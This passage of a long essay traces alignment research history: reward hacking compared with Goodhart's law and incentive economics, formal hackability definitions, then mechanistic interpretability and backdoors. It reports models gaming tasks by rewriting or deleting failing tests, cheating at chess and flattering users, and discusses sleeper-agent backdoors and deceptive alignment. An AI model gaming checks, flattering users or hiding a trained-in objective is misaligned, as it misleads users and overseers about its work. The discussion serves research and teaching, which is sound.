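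Amodei and colleagues said there was less earlier work on reward hacking than on distribution shift. They cited the economist Charles Goodhart, several theoretical papers on agents that seize control of their own reward, and research on feedback loops in advertising. They also cited an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm meant to design a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. None of their 170 references is to the economic theory of incentives, which studies how people respond to imperfect rewards, so it is fair to say they neglected that theory, though not Goodhart.

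### Goodhart, Kerr and the teacher's bonus

In 1975, Goodhart observed in his writing on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for control purposes. The familiar version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase. Manheim and Garrabrant note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (2018) that Campbell's law arguably came first. It holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more it will be corrupted and distort what it is meant to monitor.

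The management scholar Steven Kerr published his own account in 1975. The updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), describes an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. The company measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when they were underpaid but usually kept quiet when they were overpaid, so new employees soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" If the employees had been trained neural networks, alignment researchers would call this reward hacking. Kerr didn't claim to have discovered much either. In a postscript, he wrote that he suspected most readers already knew the principle and used it at home, for example by letting one child cut the cake and the other choose the first slice.

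Economists worked out why such schemes go wrong even when the measure is accurate. The best-known account is the multitask model of Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991). Suppose a teacher divides 40 hours a week between test practice and creative problem-solving, and the school can measure only test scores. On a fixed salary, she loses no pay by spending 20 hours on each. Once the school adds a bonus for high scores, an hour of test practice earns her more than an hour of problem-solving, so she shifts hours towards test practice, and she shifts more of them if the bonus is larger. The school may therefore do better with a smaller bonus than it could afford, or with none.

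Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply the multitask model to a self-driving car. Designers can easily reward a quick arrival, but find it hard to reward courtesy to other drivers. They may need to reward speed less than they could, so that the weaker and less reliable reward for courtesy still has an effect. Two years earlier, Amodei and colleagues had suggested a related measure, capping the maximum reward, but noted that a cap wouldn't stop the cleaning robot from closing its eyes. The multitask model would have given them a more precise argument for weak incentives. I don't know of any mistake it would have prevented, though, so there is little evidence here that neglecting it did harm.

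Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on the theory of incomplete contracts. A complete contract would specify what an agent receives for every action in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some things that matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match these obstacles to the reasons rewards are misspecified. For example, a term that no court could enforce corresponds to a reward that no known learning method could implement. They conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

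The paper credits economists and legal scholars with having long studied a clear analogue of the alignment problem, which it describes as relatively new to computer scientists. That analogue is the principal-agent problem, the problem of getting someone to act on your behalf. The paper's reference list also has gaps, since it includes neither Kerr nor Goodhart.

### Where the comparison with employees fails

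Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield distinguish an employee, who has her own aims and must be paid to put the employer's first, from an AI system, whose designer chooses its goal. In principle, the system and its designer therefore have no conflict, but they add that one appears anyway once the stated reward differs from what people want.

Manheim and Garrabrant's treatment of the "cobra effect" makes the difference easier to see. According to a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant write the breeder's goal as

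$$G_{A_R}=G_{A_0}+M_R$$

where $G_{A_0}$ is what the breeder wanted before the reward existed and $M_R$ is the measure the officials pay for. If the officials stop paying, $M_R$ disappears and the breeder goes back to $G_{A_0}$.

A neural network with random parameters has nothing that corresponds to $G_{A_0}$. Reinforcement learning uses the reward to change the network's parameters, so any aims the network ends up with are products of training. The reward is not a payment that the network can weigh against its other interests. Any tendencies a language model has before reinforcement learning begins also came from earlier training. The changed parameters remain after the reward stops, so the model may keep cheating when people use it.

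This also limits which of the economists' remedies apply to AI agents. A teacher on a fixed salary still teaches because she cares about her pupils or her reputation, but an agent that receives the same reward whatever it does learns nothing from that reward.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also give the example of a worker hired to carry boxes across a room. If a vase appears in her path, she walks around it even though her contract doesn't mention vases, because law, custom and her own sense of guilt fill the gap. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. They conjecture that solving alignment will require AI systems that can work out what a community would condemn. Today's language models have learned a good deal about such norms from human text, so the harder problem now is getting them to act on those norms.

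Economics therefore explains well why the reward is wrong. It has less to say about what the wrong reward will turn the agent into.

### Making the old idea exact

Alignment researchers also tried to make Goodhart's law more precise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the law as a "misspecification-amplifying effect", which keeps the flaw separate from what optimization does to it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which it happens:

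- **Regressional:** the measure equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest scores also selects for luck.
- **Extremal:** very high scores occur only in unusual conditions, where the measure and the goal are no longer related in the same way.
- **Causal:** somebody changes the measure without changing the goal, as when a teacher alters grades.
- **Adversarial:** another agent with different aims exploits the measure.

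*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) later applied these categories to reward models, which are networks that learn to score a language model's answers. For example, if good answers tend to be long only because informative answers are long, selecting for length will produce longer answers that are no better. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that too much optimization can do harm if the gap between the measure and the goal has a long-tailed distribution, meaning that huge errors are not very rare. Otherwise, the extra optimization may just be useless.

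Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for the true reward, is safe to optimize. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values the rooms equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. The proxy [1, 1, 0] leaves out the kitchen, and [1, 0, 0] leaves out the bedroom as well.

| What the robot does | True reward | Proxy [1, 1, 0] | Proxy [1, 0, 0] |
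|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans the attic only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cleans the bedroom and the kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Cleans the kitchen only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin and cleans the attic on heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The proxy [1, 0, 0] is hackable. It gives the attic alone a higher score than the other two rooms together, while the owner would rather have the two rooms. Formally, a pair of reward functions is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

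$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected totals under the two functions. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, so raising the proxy score can never lower the true one.

The proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable as long as the robot makes no random choices. A plan that scores higher than another on this proxy earns at least one more point from the attic and bedroom. The kitchen is worth only one point, so the higher-scoring plan can't have a lower true reward. If random choices are allowed, the proxy is hackable, because the coin toss in the last row scores higher than cleaning the kitchen on the proxy (0.5 to 0) but lower on the true reward (0.5 to 1).

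Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens generally. According to their abstract, if all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random) are considered, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, meaning it gives every policy the same score. The full theorem also allows the two functions to rank all policies in the same order, in which case the proxy is as good as the true reward.

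The argument is simplest for a robot that can choose at random between whole policies. Suppose the true reward and the proxy are an unhackable pair and neither function is constant. Then some policy is best under both functions and some policy is worst under both. The robot can follow the best with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise, and both scores rise with $p$. Any other policy ties with one of these mixtures on the true reward and with one on the proxy. If the two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them scores higher than the policy on one function and lower on the other, so the pair is hackable. Each policy must therefore tie with the same mixture on both functions, so the two functions rank all policies identically.

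Kerr advised managers to find out what they were really rewarding and to change it. Contract theorists explained why nobody can write down everything that matters. The theorem adds to this older idea because it applies even to a designer who knows the true reward exactly and only wants to leave some of it out, for example to give a robot a narrow task.

The result is weaker than it sounds because it concerns a pair of reward functions before any optimization. Despite the paper's title, it therefore describes a kind of misspecification. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to produce hacking. Under the definition, a reward for washing dishes is hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, even though a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find that policy.

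Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a definition that is closer to the effect. They start from a base policy, some ordinary way of behaving, and require the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. This rules out absurd proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimized for the proxy does worse on the true reward $R$ than the base policy did:

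$$J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{base},R)$$

In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true reward is negative total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Under normal driving, the two rise and fall together. When the self-driving cars were optimized for average speed, they blocked the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flowed freely while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. Adding a penalty for reaching situations that were rare under the base policy raised it to −1,150, which is better than the base policy's result.

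Laidlaw and colleagues explain that the failure occurs because optimization drives the agent into out-of-distribution states, where the correlation no longer holds. The agent itself causes this distribution shift. Other papers have used the definition, including *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025).

### Reward hacking without a reward

These definitions all require a reward function, but in recent years many people have also used "reward hacking" for cases that may not involve one. For example, a user asks a coding assistant to make a program pass its tests, and the assistant rewrites the tests instead of fixing the program. The assistant is already trained and deployed, and it receives no reward for its answer.

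Some alignment researchers objected to this usage, and a 2026 proposal gave the two phenomena separate names. *Misspecified-reward exploitation* happens in reinforcement learning, when a model earns high reward through a strategy its developers would have preferred not to reward. *Task gaming* happens when a model cheats on a task given in ordinary language, which goes against the user's intention rather than the developer's.

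Reward misspecification and reward hacking often occur together. For example, a model rewarded in training for passing tests may learn to write code that works only on those tests, and then do the same for its users. Anthropic gave this kind of explanation for similar behaviour in its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model.

Exploiting a misspecified reward and gaming a task can each occur without the other. If a reward model slightly overvalues the word "genuinely", the language model will learn to use it far too often, which exploits the reward but doesn't cheat on any task. Researchers have also induced task gaming without a misspecified reward, both by training models on documents about reward hacking and in training where every outcome was labelled correctly. Some also suspect that correct rewards can teach a model a general persistence that later turns into cheating, which would be closer to goal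 misgeneralization.

"Reward hacking" is therefore broader than "reward misspecification", because people also use it for tampering with a correct reward and for cheating that no flawed reward caused. It is also less clear, because a developer who hears that a model "reward hacks" can't tell whether repairing the reward function would help. When Palisade Research showed that language models cheat at chess, it explained the behaviour with examples of flawed training objectives, although the experiment involved no training.

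The term "specification gaming", which means satisfying the letter of an instruction or objective but not its purpose, has similar problems. Some writers treat it as a synonym for reward hacking. Others want to keep "reward hacking" for training and "specification gaming" for tasks set in a prompt. Even that division leaves hard cases. A model that deletes failing tests after a user writes "get all the tests to pass" has gamed the specification. But if the user wrote "debug this code and don't cheat", a model that deletes the same tests has arguably just disobeyed.

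## Mechanistic interpretability and backdoors compared with earlier research

"Mechanistic interpretability" refers both to the attempt to explain a neural network by reverse-engineering its internal computation and to the community that practises it. Some natural language processing researchers say they were already doing this work when that community entered the field.

### A method from computer vision

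In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) tell the history from the language researchers' side. They credit the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in 2020. Machine learning then mostly meant image classification, and interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected a network's answer. Many researchers had stopped trusting these maps. Olah recalls a senior colleague telling him that "all interpretability is bullshit", and says he wanted a name that would persuade such skeptics to take a second look.

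His project was different. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied individual neurons in an image classifier and the weights that connect them. One neuron, for example, detected cars by responding to windows above wheels. They called a group of connected features a circuit. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that the approach was new and important in computer vision.

In 2021 Olah and several colleagues, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models, and many others followed. Language researchers had been publishing analyses of what neural networks learn about grammar since at least 2016 and had held a workshop on the subject since 2018.

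### Probing and patching

One of their main tools was the probe, a small classifier trained on a network's activations, the numbers its neurons produce as it processes an input. For example, a researcher can test whether a language model represents singular and plural by running it on thousands of sentences, recording the activations at one layer, and training a probe to predict from them whether each sentence's subject is plural. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations contain that information. The classifiers that read the Sokoban agent's planned moves were also probes.

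Activation patching, the kind of replacement test that researchers proposed for rhyming couplets, can show that the model uses the information, which a probe can't. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on the first sentence and saves one component's activations. She then runs it on the second sentence, replacing that component's activations with the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris", the component carries information that affects the answer.

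In his popular guide to mechanistic interpretability, Neel Nanda credited patching to ROME, a 2022 paper on editing facts in language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two other groups had applied patching to neural networks in 2020, one of them to study gender bias in language models. Nanda also classed patching as mechanistic interpretability but not ROME, even though ROME relies on patching. It is hard to see what technical definition would separate the two.

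Other complaints appeared on social media. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the language researchers' workshop, wrote in 2023 that a paper on reading and controlling models' internal representations ignored about five years of work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". He later wrote that the line between mechanistic and other interpretability seemed to depend mainly on who the authors knew.

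The neglect had ordinary causes. The newcomers mostly shared their work on forums until mid-2023, and many language researchers didn't know their community existed. Machine learning researchers also paid little attention to language research in general. In 2020, over three times as many papers at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, cited work from the main computer vision conference as cited work from any of the main language conferences. Popular tutorials then spread this neglect, because their readings on language models often started with work from 2021 or 2022.

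Neglecting the earlier research probably did some harm. By 2019, language researchers had found that badly designed probes could appear to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, and they had developed baselines to catch this. Saphra and Wiegreffe say the newer community is repeating the same debates, such as whether a pattern in the activations has any causal role. They don't estimate how much time was lost.

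Saphra and Wiegreffe also give the newcomers credit. Induction heads are the best example. An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier words to the current one. If a story has mentioned "Anna Kowalski" and "Anna" comes up again, a model can predict "Kowalski" by finding the earlier "Anna" and copying what came next. Anthropic's researchers showed how heads work together to do this, whereas earlier work had mostly described heads one at a time. Potts (2025) says in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the discovery led to better state space models, an alternative to the standard design for language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newcomers with making the field popular, which brought in students and grants.

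### Casper's pairs

Casper's 2023 critique was broader. He and his colleagues had written a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks. Only one of its 21 subsections was about circuits, and only four drew much of their material from safety researchers. He then listed pairs of newer and older ideas that he thought were the same or nearly so.

One pair is circuit analysis and program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from a description of what they should do. Casper divides circuit analysis into guessing what algorithm a network runs and testing the guess. He argues that guessing amounts to writing a program that explains the network, and that decades of work on program synthesis show how badly this scales. Circuit researchers had avoided the difficulty by choosing processes simple enough to work out by hand. Other researchers already had automatic methods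 for turning networks into decision trees or short programs.

Readers objected that "reinventing" was too strong a word. One pointed out that circuit researchers had openly compared their work to recovering source code from a compiled program. Another argued that almost any scientific explanation could count as program synthesis, including equations for the movement of the stars. Casper replied that the comparison with compiled programs had led to analogies but no methods. His argument is more convincing as a warning about difficulty than as an example of renaming.

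He was on firmer ground with contrast-consistent search, a 2022 method for finding out from a model's activations which statements it represents as true. Nobody has to label the statements. A probe instead assigns a probability of truth $p^+$ to a statement and $p^-$ to its negation, and training minimizes

$$\left[p^+-(1-p^-)\right]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is small when at least one of them is close to zero. Casper would have called this contrastive probing. The paper used the word "probe", but he says it did not engage with the probing literature, where researchers had already trained probes without labels. He described his objections as nitpicks. The training rule may deserve its own name, but someone looking for work on probing could easily miss a method called "search".

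Researchers sometimes fail to cite work they have read. A commenter on Casper's post raised Atticus Geiger's academic research on causal abstraction and suspected that safety researchers had not engaged with it deeply. One of the developers of causal scrubbing, the new method in question, replied that they knew Geiger's work well, thought their own was importantly different, and had apparently forgotten to cite his in their post.

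### Entanglement and superposition

Casper's most detailed example concerns neurons that respond to several things at once. He argues that the safety community's terms "polysemanticity" and "superposition" largely duplicate "entanglement", which was the more standard term in deep learning.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made entanglement a research topic in 2012. Suppose a network represents each photograph of a face with two numbers, and the photographs differ only in lighting and head angle. The representation is disentangled if one number tracks lighting and the other tracks angle, and entangled if each number changes with both. Most later research aimed to train generative models, which produce new images, so that each number would control one factor.

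Olah and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated inputs. One neuron in their image classifier responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Polysemanticity is very close to entanglement, described at the level of a single neuron.

Superposition is a proposed explanation for polysemanticity. The idea is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested this by training a small network to squeeze a list of features $x$ into a shorter list of numbers $h$ and then recover it:

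$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h+b)$$

Here $W$ is a table of learned weights, $b$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network had five features to store and only two numbers in $h$. If features were often active together, it kept the two most important and dropped the others. It stored more than two when features were rarely active.

The scheme is only worth using if features are rarely active together, as an example with five features shows. Their directions have length one and are spaced evenly around a circle, 72° apart, and every offset is −0.31. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, its own reading is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. Its two neighbours each overlap with it by 0.31, which the offset cancels, and the other two readings are negative, so ReLU sets them to zero. The network recovers the right feature, though too weakly. But if features 1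 and 3 are active together, both of their readings fall below zero and are also set to zero, while feature 2, which lies between them, wrongly gets a reading of 0.31.

Entanglement can occur without superposition. In the photograph example, two factors share two numbers, so they don't have to overlap. If each number mixes lighting and angle in equal parts, rotating the axes by 45° can separate them. But when five features share two numbers, no rotation can give each feature its own number. "Entanglement" covers both cases, while "superposition" refers only to the second, which is harder to undo. Critics are therefore mostly wrong that "superposition" renames an older concept, though they are mostly right about "polysemanticity".

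Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used the words "polysemous" and "superposition" in 2016, before the AI safety community adopted them. They called words with several meanings, such as "bank", polysemous, and said a model may represent such a word as a superposition, or sum, of one vector for each meaning. The safety community reused these terms in a setting where many researchers already said "entanglement".

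The charge of neglect is partly right. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that resolving polysemantic neurons was "essentially the problem studied" in the older literature on disentanglement, but that this literature tended to focus on known features in generative models. Casper complains that they cited no paper from it and engaged with it too little, and he doubts that the focus on generative models made it less relevant.

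Elhage and colleagues handled earlier research much better two years later, as Casper acknowledges. They state that superposition "isn't a novel idea", cite Arora's work as the earliest they know of, and explain how their question differs from disentanglement. They also use a result from compressed sensing, which studies how to recover a long list of mostly zeros from a few measurements. If at most $k$ of $n$ features are active at once, the number of measurements needed grows at least in proportion to $k\log(n/k)$, which limits how much superposition a network can use.

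They also identified sparse coding as a natural way to find the hidden features. They noted that the technique was already called sparse coding in neuroscience, dictionary learning in computer science and sparse frame design in mathematics, so established fields evidently rename each other's ideas too. Sparse autoencoders, which are based on the same idea, became one of the safety community's most popular tools in 2023. Language researchers had been using sparse codes to interpret word representations since at least 2018, and safety researchers might have saved some time by reading that work earlier.

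The improvement was uneven. Another Anthropic paper from 2022 introduced softmax linear units, which make neurons in the same layer compete so that each responds to fewer things. Casper says the paper engaged very little with earlier work on such competition. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had already used a form of it.

In *Distributed Representations*, an informal note from 2023, Olah revisited a still older idea, that a brain or network may represent each item across many neurons. Suppose a network has to represent 16 objects, one for each combination of four colours and four shapes. It could use eight neurons, one for each colour and one for each shape. It could also use only four, giving each object its own pattern of active neurons, just as four binary digits can encode 16 numbers. Researchers have called both schemes "distributed". Olah calls the first composition and the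 second superposition. He argues that composition lets a later neuron easily pick out everything red, while superposition uses fewer neurons. He did not claim novelty and asked readers for any earlier work that drew the same distinction.

The reader who voted Casper's post down argued that people don't see every consequence of what they know, so a new framing can bring out something that was hard to see in the old one. Another wrote that groups often use different names for one idea and that the names can preserve useful differences in perspective. This reader also asked whether any paper on entanglement had made the same points as Anthropic's with similar experiments. Casper did not name one, but answered that the separate vocabularies had confused and limited him, and that research on disentanglement had produced useful methods for building interpretable models while the safety community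 had not. His experience is evidence of harm, but from only one researcher.

### One name for two communities

Since then, the older community has largely adopted the newer name. Saphra and Wiegreffe observed in 2024 that many natural language processing (NLP) researchers had started calling their work mechanistic, partly because students and funders were looking for mechanistic work. They warned that the shared label could hide a continuing division, since the newcomers still tended to avoid NLP venues.

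The researchers, at least, now work together more. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, safety organisations and several universities. They include Nanda, Casper and Geiger, whose group was one of the two that used patching in 2020. In August 2025, Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire were organising a meeting of academic and industry researchers on the field's next five years. Potts, who was preparing a paper for it, urged the field to "diversify away from AI safety". He thought interpretability had not yet come close to making AI safer, and pointed out that people discovered that OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users extremely from the model's behaviour, with no known help from analysis of its internals.

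Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work from the rest of interpretability. By 2026, safety researchers commonly used "mech interp" for any method of examining a model's internals, including probes, so the term had come to cover most of the field. Some now call his original project of reverse-engineering models "ambitious mech interp".

### Backdoors

Safety researchers kept the existing name for backdoors, or trojans, which are behaviours planted in a model that appear only when a trigger, such as a secret password, is present. An attacker can plant one through data poisoning, by adding a small number of altered examples to the training set.

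Security researchers had studied backdoors for years. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a classifier of American street signs to read stop signs with a particular sticker as speed limit signs. The backdoor could persist after they retrained the network for another task. Others developed ways to detect backdoors, reconstruct their triggers and remove them. But Casper's *EIS VIII* (2023) describes a 2022 study in which Wenger and colleagues used an ordinary object as the trigger, by relabelling training images that already contained it, and several detection methods failed.

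In 2024, Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* reported that backdoors in language models can survive standard safety training. Earlier research had already planted backdoors and shown that they can outlast further training. Security researchers mainly wanted to know what an attacker could do to a model and how a defender could stop it. Anthropic asked a newer question, whether safety training would remove deceptive behaviour that a model had somehow acquired, and used a planted backdoor as a stand-in for that behaviour.

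A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training to protect a different objective. Like a backdoored model, it would look normal until it encountered a trigger, in this case a sign that training was over. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on the website of the safety organisation FAR.AI, makes this comparison and treats the attacker as a way to study the worst case. Casper goes further, arguing in *EIS VIII* that an engineer who has to find and repair the fault faces nearly the same task in both cases, whatever caused it. In a 2023 interview with the podcast AXRP, he also named trojans and deceptive alignment together as problems that ordinary testing would almost never find.

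One reader, Charlie Steiner, called it "a big stretch" to say that deception is basically just trojans. Trojan detectors look for a sharp change in behaviour when a cue appears. Deception depends more on how a model reasons, and on our standards for judging that reasoning, so deceptive behaviour may not look very different from honest behaviour. Some detectors also start with the wrong answer the trojan produces and search only for the trigger, whereas nobody knows in advance what a deceptive model will do.

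Casper agreed that working out what deception looks like might be the most important part of the problem, but considered it separate from diagnosing a model. He accepted another of Steiner's objections and added it to his post. Most trojans in research cause misbehaviour as soon as the trigger appears, while a deceptive model might gain power gradually, with no single moment when it obviously goes wrong. Casper suggested that researchers plant trojans with similarly subtle effects and test whether existing methods can find them.
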